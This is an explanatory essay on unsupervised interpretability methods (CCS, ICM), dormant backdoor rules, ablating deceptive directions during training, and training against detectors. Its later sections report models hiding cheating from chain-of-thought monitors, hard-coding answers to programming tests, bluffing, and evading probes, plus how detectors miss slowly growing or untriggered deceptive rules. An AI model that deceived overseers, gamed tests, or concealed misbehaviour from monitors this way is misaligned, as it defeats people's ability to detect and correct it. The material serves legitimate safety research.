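### Where an imperfect method is good enough

An imperfect method is most useful when people can easily check its findings and correct mistakes. If an auditor follows up 50 suspicious directions and finds two real problems, the search was probably worth the effort, even if it missed others. A noisy anomaly detector can help decide which conversations people should read, and a small local volume can be a reason to examine a model more closely. Imperfect methods can also be used to monitor training, as long as an alarm only starts an investigation.

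Choosing between identical classifiers is riskier, because an overseer who misunderstands the features may pick the wrong one and has no labelled examples to reveal the mistake. Switching off every direction that an alarm identifies during training would be riskier still, because a false alarm could destroy a useful skill.

Oversight methods need to be most reliable when people treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety. A company that releases a model because a search found no unwanted direction needs to know that the search would have found one if it existed. A detector meant to stop a model's first irreversible action must be built without examples of earlier failures, and if it blocks much ordinary work, people will be tempted to turn it off.

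## Whether an unsupervised method can tell which generalization is unwanted

SHIFT could correct a classifier because the researchers already knew that gender should not determine who is classified as a nurse. GRASP removed the largest part of a weight change without anyone inspecting it, but its developers had chosen data in which that part was probably unwanted. A method that needed no such judgement could protect people from behaviour they had not anticipated. However, three separate arguments suggest that no method can reliably identify unwanted generalizations from a network and unlabelled data alone.

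### Finding a rule without knowing whether anyone wants it

The best-known theorem on this subject concerns a related problem, learning disentangled representations. Researchers often assume that a few hidden factors, such as the size and brightness of an object in a picture, produce the data. A disentangled representation gives each factor its own coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find such a representation for arbitrary data from unlabelled examples alone.

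A case with two factors shows why. Let size z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent, each following the same bell curve, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that draws pictures from z₁ and z₂ can therefore be rewritten to use u₁ and u₂ and still produce the same pictures equally often. Changing u₁ alters both size and brightness, so a representation that separates one pair of factors mixes the other. More pictures would not help to choose between the pairs, because both programs predict them equally well. Locatello and colleagues' theorem extends this to two or more independent factors with any distributions that have a density.

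An added assumption can distinguish z₁ and z₂ from u₁ and u₂. Suppose z₁ and z₂ instead take every value between −1 and 1 equally often, so that the points (z₁, z₂) fill a square. The formula for u₁ and u₂ turns the square into a diamond, where u₁ and u₂ are no longer independent, because u₂ must be zero when u₁ is at its maximum. Someone who assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent factors can use this dependence to recover the original axes. Without the linearity assumption, the theorem applies again, because a nonlinear transformation can mix the factors and still fill the square evenly.

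In practice, the assumptions built into existing methods were not enough. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that researchers need explicit labels, implicit supervision, or suitable assumptions about both the method and the data.

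The theorem covers only methods that use data alone, so it does not rule out finding modules in a trained network. The weights provide much more information, because training has already fixed a particular computation. For example, the weights of a clock-arithmetic network contain its frequencies. Assumptions still matter, though. Weight decomposition, for instance, assumes that each input uses few parts.

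A network's weights do not determine which module people want. Suppose two kennel clubs have the same dog classifier and the same unlabelled photographs. One wants the classifier to use snouts because its members often crop out the ears, while the other wants it to use ears because its dogs wear muzzles. An unsupervised method receives the same input from both clubs and must return the same answer, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. This argument assumes only that the method sees nothing but the network and the data, and that people with the same network and data can want different things.

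The best reply is that people's wishes are seldom so opposed, so a sensible default could replace the missing judgement. One possible default is to treat the simpler rule as the intended one, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a reason for caution. In singular learning theory, a solution with loss ℓ and complexity λ has the approximate score

nℓ + λ ln n

after n examples, and the solution with the lower score is favoured. Suppose the intended rule has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler, unwanted rule, but a complexity 10 higher. The unwanted rule is then favoured until n reaches about 9,100, even though the data already count against it. The formula describes Bayesian learning, which gradient descent may follow only loosely, but it shows that simplicity is not a safe stand-in for what people intend.

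### Looking for truth through consistency

Truth would be a better default. Most overseers want true answers, and truth has a logical structure that a method can look for. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
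2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself.
3. Find a direction in the activations that turns each version into a probability p of being true.

The direction has to minimize the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

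The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to one. The second penalizes uncertainty, since otherwise the method could assign 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five language models and ten data sets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on labelled activations gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead one model by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy in their evaluation, and suggested that the logic of "and" could in principle identify the "true" end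 without labels.

### Other properties that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS condition perfectly. The table compares a truth probe with a probe that only checks whether the question mentions an animal. Each cell gives the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question.

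| Question | Truth probe | Animal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| CCS loss | 0 | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any chosen set of answers, another probe exists that gives those answers and has the same loss. They point out that the theorems do not show that a direction in the activations can express these other probes, or that training would find them.

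Their experiments show that this can happen. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The accuracy of CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The simpler methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did CCS in many runs, depending on its random starting point. When the prompts included a random opinion from a character called Alice, all the methods tracked her opinion.

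A subtler version gave examples in which Alice answered correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the direction found in the experiment with explicit opinions might represent only whether two words in the prompt match. Even then, it would not represent truth.

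*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) traces much of the planted feature's advantage to the confidence term in the CCS loss, which penalizes probabilities near 0.5. On five data sets where CCS worked well, this term alone gave accuracies of 81–100%, while the consistency term alone gave 60–70%. A probe can reach probabilities near 0 or 1 most easily along a direction where the activations vary a lot. Suppose truth shifts the activations by 1 in either direction and Alice's opinion shifts them by 3. For a probe vector of length one, both directions are perfectly consistent, but the truth direction gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, for a CCS loss of about 0.07, while Alice's gives 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of about 0.002.

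Schouten and Bloem therefore measure consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction, which turns the search into an eigenvector calculation. Their method performs about as well as CCS but doesn't depend on a random start. In the example with Alice, however, it would give the two directions equal scores, and when eigenvalues are equal, the choice of directions is arbitrary. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately to remove distracting features.

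Burns has argued that a model probably represents only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and then identify the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Burns has also suggested using questions too hard for humans, on which the model's representation of human opinion should be uncertain while its own belief is confident. This would not work on questions that people answer confidently but wrongly.

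### Labels that fit together

*Internal coherence maximization* (ICM) uses the model's knowledge more fully. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels D with a high value of

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

P measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that both have the label "true", and α sets the balance between P and I in the score U. The search starts from about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises, or occasionally if U falls. The model can then learn from the finished labels.

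The table gives percent accuracy on three tasks. The last column uses the benchmark's correct labels for the first two tasks and labels from individual people for the third.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

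Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. This is strong evidence that a pretrained model already contains usable versions of concepts such as helpfulness, and that people can elicit them without labelling examples.

ICM doesn't work for a preference that the model has no reason to guess. Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. The kennel clubs present the same difficulty, since nothing in the input identifies which preference to follow. Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended.

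Human input also enters through pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that the pretrained model supplies the assumptions about which labels are plausible. The paper calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised, even though the search for coherent labels uses no supervision. *Position* (2026) makes a related argument about computer vision, asking researchers to specify which parts of a method use no labels and which depend on human supervision or assumptions about the data.

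Follow-up work has weakened the case for ICM. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues came close to its results with much simpler methods, such as feeding the model's own answers back to it as examples. They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original settings. When the task was to choose the better answer, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a user without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

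### Stress tests

Most of these results come from data in which truth is the obvious pattern. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder data sets and tested CCS, several other probes and a method similar to ICM that uses less compute. Each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and one of the two, chosen at random, had a distracting feature. More prominent features reduced accuracy more. When the feature was a character agreeing with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

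A test with political statements was closer to a choice between two real generalizations. The prompts asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly all the methods gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its correctness. Only some combinations of many probes avoided this. A probe trained on labels from an easy task, recognizing true comparisons of numbers, also followed political leaning.

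The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, which have no agreed answer, and found that the methods scored both with similar confidence. This is a problem for proposals that rely on confidence to separate a model's beliefs from human opinion. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised probes and adding labels from easy tasks. Both helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably, and *Cluster-norm* did not change their conclusions.

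### Rules that have not yet acted

Even an obvious unwanted rule is hard to find if it never acts on the sample. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = g(x) + w·max(0, y − 2030)

where y is the year given in the prompt, g is the network's normal behaviour and w is a weight. The derivative of the output with respect to w is max(0, y − 2030). If no prompt in the sample is dated later than 2026, this derivative is zero on every prompt. The curvature along w, which is proportional to the average squared derivative, is then also zero, whether w is 0 or 1,000. The Fisher information depends on the sample in the same way, so it is zero too. The direction looks just like the many flat directions that come from the architecture.

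A few relevant prompts would hardly change a dormant rule's rank, because averaging dilutes them. Many language models use smooth functions instead of a strict cutoff, so a dormant rule may still have a slight effect. But a method that ranks directions by curvature would still put it near the bottom.

Perturbation methods are the best reply, because they can switch on a rule that no prompt triggers. If an activation holds the year, adding 10 to it makes a 2026 prompt look like one from 2036, and the extra term changes from 0 to 6w. Mack and Turner's search found two planted backdoors this way without using their triggers.

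The push must be large enough to trigger the rule. Adding 3 would have no effect, so a search that follows slopes would have no slope to follow toward a larger push. In a space of 4,096 activations, a random vector of length one typically overlaps with any given direction by about 1/64. A search that starts from a random vector would therefore need a length of about 256 to trigger the rule, and a push that large might turn the model's answers into gibberish. A rule with two conditions, such as a date and a user's name, would require the right push on both. The rule's effect must also be large. Mack and Turner's search missed the backdoor that only replaced addition with multiplication.

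Decomposing the weights could also help, because the parts must add up to the original weights. The decomposition must therefore include the weights of a dormant rule, perhaps in a remainder that no sampled input uses. An auditor might notice that this remainder is large, but she would still have to work out what it does and when. Cryptographic results rule out any universal test for planted behaviour, so better search methods cannot completely solve this problem.

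Training on only safe examples causes similar but milder problems. Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could rank safe computer scripts above malicious ones when 99% or 100% of the training scripts were safe. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. No method that learned from these scripts scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead of the scripts scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, training CCS only on correct solutions made it worse, but training it only on incorrect ones did not.

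### How much supervision would be enough

If a search has already produced the right candidate, a few labels may be enough to pick it out, as with DivDis. One label can show which end of a CCS direction means "true", if someone knows the right answer.

That condition is hard to meet when a model knows more than its overseers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall, but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. An honest model would report its best guess about sunshine. Another model might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true, and both would get perfect marks in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an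 honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof does not cover methods that examine a model's internals, so there is good reason to combine labels with a search for directions.

Another approach uses a trusted data set, made up of cases in which people judge that the model behaves as intended. Anomaly detection might then catch a dormant rule when it first affects the model's behavior. Someone still has to decide whether a flagged case is harmful or just new. The approach also fails if the unwanted rule was already active in the trusted cases, as a habit of flattery might be.

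Reading descriptions of the directions takes the least data. Someone who likes poems about the sun could pick "mentions the sun" from a list without ranking any poems. This works when the descriptions are accurate and the unwanted concept is clearly irrelevant, as gender was for SHIFT. But descriptions usually come from examples that activate a direction, so to describe a rule that acts only after 2030, someone would first have to think of including prompts with future dates.

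## Removing unwanted directions during training as a route to inner alignment

Vaintrob and Rimsky described a way to remove an unwanted rule before it affects a network's behavior. In their hypothetical scenario, a company fears that the giant network it is training will become deceptively aligned. The company is confident that the network is entirely safe at about the level of GPT-4, and that it will stay safe as it becomes far more capable, as long as deceptive alignment never develops. The company also has a version of the sphere search that takes little compute, needs no labels and always works, so it checks constantly for new generalization directions and ablates them as they begin to appear. A deceptive rule would lose its influence soon after it formed, and the network would return to its older, safe ways of generalizing.

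The two researchers did not believe that this would work so simply. They could already imagine about a dozen critiques of even this idealized version, and offered it only as a motivating example. They did not list the critiques, but the scenario relies on at least seven assumptions:

1. The early network is safe.
2. Deceptive alignment is the only failure to prevent.
3. Deception takes the form of a separate module.
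4. The search can see that module before it matters.
5. Someone can tell it apart from a useful new skill.
6. Ablation removes all of it, and it does not grow back.
7. The search takes little enough compute to run throughout training.

### A safe starting point

There is a reasonable case that today's language models, which are far more capable than GPT-4, are not plotting against anyone. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 essay, argues that these models are mostly helpful and honest, and quotes Evan Hubinger as largely agreeing. It also repeats Ryan Greenblatt's list of their bad habits, which include overselling unfinished work, making failures less obvious and cheating on tasks.

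Later training could make a network that behaves safely deceptive by strengthening a direction it already has. A search for new directions could miss this change because it treats everything already in the network as its baseline. Directions for character traits, called persona vectors, exist after a fraction of a percent of pretraining.

A network that can portray a liar does not necessarily have a hidden goal, and the search could also track how strongly the network relies on old directions. This is sensible, but it means looking for directions that have grown stronger rather than ones that are new, and training strengthens a great many directions.

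### One failure or several

At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger gave three separate reasons to expect inner misalignment and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes them.

| Source of misalignment | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Scaling up pretraining | 5–10% |
| Reinforcement learning that favours a misaligned persona | 10–15% |
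| Reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward gaining influence | 20–25% |

If we take the middle of each range and treat the three risks as independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 37%. Eliminating only the largest risk would lower that to 19%. These estimates rest on one researcher's judgements, and Hubinger has since become less worried about pretraining.

Deception could, however, let any of these three problems escape notice, so a method that reliably blocked it might help with all of them. Failures without deception are also more likely to show up in ordinary tests. This argument holds when people can recognise bad behaviour, but it fails for a model that has learned to produce whatever its raters like, because such a model can mislead people without planning to. Vaintrob and Rimsky warned that dozens of other catastrophic kinds of misalignment would need other algorithms,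 which did not yet exist.

### Deception as a module or as a use of shared skills

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives a reason to hope that deception would have its own mechanism. Sensor readings are normally coherent because the world is, but after tampering they are coherent only because someone designed them to be. This suggests that different parts of a model predict normal and tampered readings. A deceptively aligned system would likewise behave well for an unusual reason, based on what it expects its overseers to do.

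However, a system can behave well for an unusual reason without much separate machinery. To behave well for show, it has to predict what people will check and plan around it, but a good tutor also predicts what a student will notice, and a good assistant also plans. Suppose deception depends equally on 100 directions and useful work needs 95 of them. Vaintrob and Rimsky's projection protects those 95, so a step spread evenly over all 100 keeps only a twentieth of its squared length and does only 5% as much damage to the deceptive rule. The step would have to be about 4.5 times as long to make up for this, and the quadratic formula used here might not hold that far out.

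The five unshared directions could still be the important ones, even though they are few. Haseeb and Tahir's experiment gives this some support, since replacing the outputs of five attention heads prevented most of one model's misaligned answers. But that model had learned this behaviour from a short fine-tuning run on one kind of bad advice. Deception that developed along with the rest of the network could be much harder to separate from it.

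Nate Soares is more pessimistic. In a 2023 passage quoted in the April 2026 essay, he expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts with no separate "goal", whose eventual behaviour depends on how they resolve their internal tensions. If he is right, there may be no deceptive module to find during training, only parts that each look harmless. The essay tentatively argues instead that continued alignment training will instil good traits and maintain them, in which case the search would find little. The ablation scheme is most useful in the intermediate case, where deception develops but stays in a separate part.

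### Seeing the module in time

A search for new directions can miss a rule that grows slowly. Suppose a network's reliance on a deceptive rule increases by 2% at each checkpoint, and the search reports only directions that have grown by at least 50% since the previous checkpoint. The search would never report the rule, even though the network's reliance on it would be about seven times as great after 100 checkpoints. Comparing each checkpoint with the early network instead would flag the rule at the 21st checkpoint, but many useful skills would have grown as much by then. The search may also miss a rule that no sampled input triggers.

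Directions that people already know can also go out of date. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examined models that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to bluff on problems whose answers they could not derive. Before this training, a probe on the activations could tell whether a problem was solvable, with 99% accuracy for one of the starting models. Scores above zero meant "solvable". In the ten runs from that model that ended in bluffing, the same probe gave solvable problems average scores of 22 to 27 and unsolvable ones 2 to 13, so the old cutoff would have classified the typical unsolvable problem as solvable. The model still represented the difference, and the probe still ranked the two kinds of problem almost perfectly, but finding the new cutoff would have required new labelled examples.

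*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found a larger shift in models that learned to hard-code answers to programming tests. Probes trained to detect deception in general scored about 0.99 before the models learned to do this and between 0.38 and 0.66 afterward, where 0.5 is guessing. A new probe trained on examples from the task scored 1.00. The shift occurred even when no detector was used in training the models. The models also became more likely to describe hard-coding as acceptable, so they may have stopped representing it as a kind of deception.

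An unsupervised search has an advantage here because it would start over at every checkpoint rather than rely on an old direction. But people would then have to identify the deceptive rule again each time, and their earlier labels for "deception" might no longer match it.

### Telling deception from a new skill

Read literally, the scenario has the company ablate every new direction, which would keep the network close to its early level of ability. The company therefore has to choose which new directions to remove, and an unsupervised method cannot make that choice. It would be hard even for people who could interpret the directions well. For example, predicting what a reader will overlook helps a model write a clear explanation, but it would also help the model hide a mistake.

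The company could test each direction before deleting it, by ablating it in a copy of the network and comparing the copy with the original on many tasks. If the copy is only worse at French, the company can discard the copy and leave the direction in the original. If the copy behaves differently only when nobody seems to be watching, the direction should be investigated further. Deleting a useful direction by mistake may also do limited harm, because further training can restore a lost skill. But a network that readily relearns a useful skill may relearn a deceptive one just as easily.

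### Removing all of it for good

Vaintrob and Rimsky called the ablation of a module "provably robust", assuming that the two rules run in independent modules, so that disabling one module would keep its rule from acting at any level. Their evidence for independence covered only the top components of each module, in a small image classifier they had trained on each rule separately. They also did not report training the network further after an ablation, which would be necessary to test whether the disabled rule returns.

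Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* warns that if the training data favor learning a concept, removing a fixed direction for it from the gradient will eventually fail, because the concept will regrow in another form. Consistent with this, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found in one case that misalignment suppressed using a labelled direction returned during a second pass through the data. With GRASP, it did not return over three passes, so regrowth is not inevitable in a short run.

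A small example shows how a blocked rule can return. Suppose an unwanted rule can act through a weight a or, less efficiently, through a weight b, and the loss is

(1 − a − 0.1b)²

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent removes 90% of the error in the network's output in about ten steps, almost entirely by changing a. If we hold a at zero, gradient descent removes the same error by changing b, but takes about 1,150 steps. The ablation therefore slows the learning of the unwanted rule by a factor of about 100 but doesn't prevent it.

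Now let a wanted rule h also be able to fit the data, so that the loss with a blocked is

(1 − 0.1b − 0.5h)²

Starting from zero, gradient descent moves h five times as far as b. When the loss reaches zero, the unwanted rule supplies only 4% of the output, and training no longer increases it. Goodfire's main principle for such methods is similar: to avoid fighting gradient descent. An intervention doesn't have to block every route to the unwanted rule if it leaves an easier route to a good one.

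Whether removal lasts may therefore depend on why the unwanted rule had a low loss. In the pure case of inner misalignment, the intended goal scores just as well in training, so the network can adopt it without a higher loss. But if raters score convincing falsehoods above honest answers, honesty has the higher loss, and further training pushes the network back toward the removed rule.

If ablation removes only part of an unwanted goal, further training might not remove the rest. Training can correct a network that calculates badly because wrong answers increase the loss, but a leftover goal that doesn't increase the loss produces no signal to remove it.

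### Running the search throughout training

If a company searched at 500 checkpoints and wanted to add no more than 10% to its training compute, each search could use only 0.02% of the training compute. A full Hessian analysis would need far more, because the compute it requires grows much faster with the size of the network than training compute does.

Reading a network's internals can be cheap once somebody knows what to look for. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a language model for dealing with its own false statements. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and they estimate that having a larger model with web search judge the same attempts would have cost about $344,000. But the larger model had first supplied the labels for training the probes, so a search without labels could not save money this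 way.

The company could save compute by searching only during post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained network into an assistant, but it would then have to assume that pretraining had left nothing dangerous in the network. Goodfire expects most of the early benefits of interpretability in training to come during post-training.

### Training favours whatever a detector misses

Even if all seven assumptions held at the start, repeated removal could undermine them, because each round leaves behind whatever the search missed. For example, suppose we start with a large set of variants of a network, all honest. In each round of training, 10% of the honest variants become deceptive. A detector catches 90% of the newly deceptive ones, and copies of the remaining variants replace those caught.

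| Rounds | Deceptive variants among the survivors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 42% |

The detector still catches 90% of new deception, but it flags none of the survivors after each round, so it cannot detect the deception that has accumulated in them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours aligned thoughts, but also unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law. The argument requires only that the detector misses some deception and that training continues from whatever passes. It applies even if the network isn't scheming and the detector is well made.

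The argument shows the direction of the pressure but not its strength. A real training run involves one network, not a population, and I chose the 10% figure arbitrarily. If honest solutions are easy to reach and undetected deception rarely arises, the pressure mostly favors honesty. If honesty greatly reduces reward, the pressure may mostly favor concealment. Experiments have found both outcomes.

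### The case for using interpretability in training

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example, an approach it calls intentional design. For example, ordinary training on mathematics text written in pirate slang teaches a model both the mathematics and the slang. Goodfire splits the weight update into parts with readable labels, so that a person, or a language model following written principles, could keep the mathematics and leave out the slang. The alternative is to guess in advance which unintended lessons a data set contains, and emergent misalignment shows that such guesses can be badly wrong.

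Neel Nanda, quoted in the April 2026 essay, adds that all alignment training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but never on its internals. Internals might even provide better evidence on some questions, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being observed.

The hallucination experiment is Goodfire's main evidence. Probes flagged claims that were probably false, and the model could then keep, withdraw or correct each one. Other probes scored its attempts. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not fool them by changing its own activations. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%:

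| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text improve what the model writes next | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the false claims themselves | 13 |

Only the first row measures a lasting change in how the model writes. Without this training, the original model achieved a reduction of around 31% with the same monitoring and with corrections in the text. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it did not improve by making fewer claims. The reward probes worked just as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, which is the most encouraging result for anyone worried that training could make a detector stop working.

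Prasad and colleagues caution that more optimization might change this. The same outside model both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, though the researchers checked its work by hand. Hallucination is also a favourable case, because a model that doubts a claim can easily withdraw it, whereas a system with a hidden goal would have to give something up to become honest.

*Steering RL Training* compares remedies for reward hacking. One remedy, a penalty based on a probe that was right only about 80% of the time, eliminated the hacking in every run. A minority of runs showed signs that the model had learned to evade the probe.

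### The case for keeping it as a test

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the techniques they use to find out how it produced that output. He says that once a model has trained against such a technique, people can no longer see its misbehaviour where they most need to.

Training on a detector, rather than only testing with it, can greatly reduce the share of passing models that are aligned. Suppose 20% of training runs produce an aligned model, and the detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers use the detector only at the end, and start again from scratch after each failure, 69% of the models that pass are aligned. If they train on the detector, and a misaligned model can learn to pass through a slight change that leaves its goals intact, the share may stay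 near 20%. If they use each failure to adjust their next attempt, the share is somewhere in between.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped making it obvious in the reasoning. *The Obfuscation Atlas* studied detectors that read activations and found that training against them could produce either honesty or hidden deception. Stronger penalties for detected deception and for straying from the original model's behaviour made honesty more likely. With strong enough penalties, honest models passed their programming tests as often as models that had never had a reason to cheat. This is encouraging for training with detectors, but the researchers knew what cheating looked like in their environment and could check the result.

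Steven Byrnes accepts the objection for language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he calls the straightforward version almost certainly a very bad idea, but he thinks a different kind of system could avoid the most direct form of the problem. People care about a friend's suffering even when the friend is far away, so the brain's reward signals seem to respond to beliefs. Byrnes suggests that this works because the brain learns beliefs and desires separately. In a system with the same separation, a detector could read the beliefs and its output could be used to train only the desires, so that no gradient would directly train the beliefs to evade the detector. He later added that if undetected deception happened by chance, the reward could still reinforce it.

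The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends reading a model's written reasoning as one of several layers of protection, because this check will miss harm that takes little reasoning. To keep the check working, the brief advises developers, other things being equal, not to train the reasoning to "look nice".

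Keeping a test separate from training is hard in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning to the training signal. One error also affected Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A company that can make this mistake with text anyone can read could also make it with probes.

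Goodfire proposes a compromise, using fast tools during training and slower, more thorough ones for a final test. This is attractive, but Goodfire concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent things, which would limit their independence. The April 2026 essay also recommends that researchers work out which measures to train on and which to hold back. For mild problems such as hallucination, where the model has an easy honest alternative, the results so far justify using these tools carefully in training. A test kept out of training matters most for deceptive alignment, so I would keep the best detectors for that test.

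### Failure, added protection or understanding

The ablation scheme cannot guarantee inner alignment, because all seven of its assumptions have to hold. Even if each had an independent 80% chance, they would all hold only 21% of the time. Some look less likely than 80%, especially the assumptions that deception forms a separate module and that it does not grow back after being removed. But these objections don't show that removing directions would be useless, because a safety measure can fail often and still prevent some disasters.

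Whether ablating unwanted directions during training would lower overall risk depends on how it affects other safety checks. Suppose deception would develop in 30% of training runs and the other checks would catch half of those cases, leaving undetected deception in 15% of runs. If ablation prevented 40% of cases and the other checks still caught half of the rest, that figure would fall to 9%. But if the remaining deception was harder to detect and the other checks caught only 10% of it, the figure would be about 16%, slightly worse than without ablation. In a useful trial, researchers would therefore plant a deceptive rule, remove it, continue training for a long time, and then look for the rule with a method that wasn't used to remove it.

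A more cautious company could use the search only for understanding. When a suspicious direction appeared, people would study what it did and which data had strengthened it, without changing the weights. Redwood Research points out that a way to detect misalignment also lets researchers study how to prevent or remove it, by trying methods and checking the results against the detector. This still applies some selection, since people keep the methods that seem to work, but far less than an automatic system would. If people make 50 yes-or-no decisions over a training run, they use at most 50 bits of information about what the detector can pick up. An automatic system that judged 20 directions at each of 500 checkpoints would make 10,000 such decisions.
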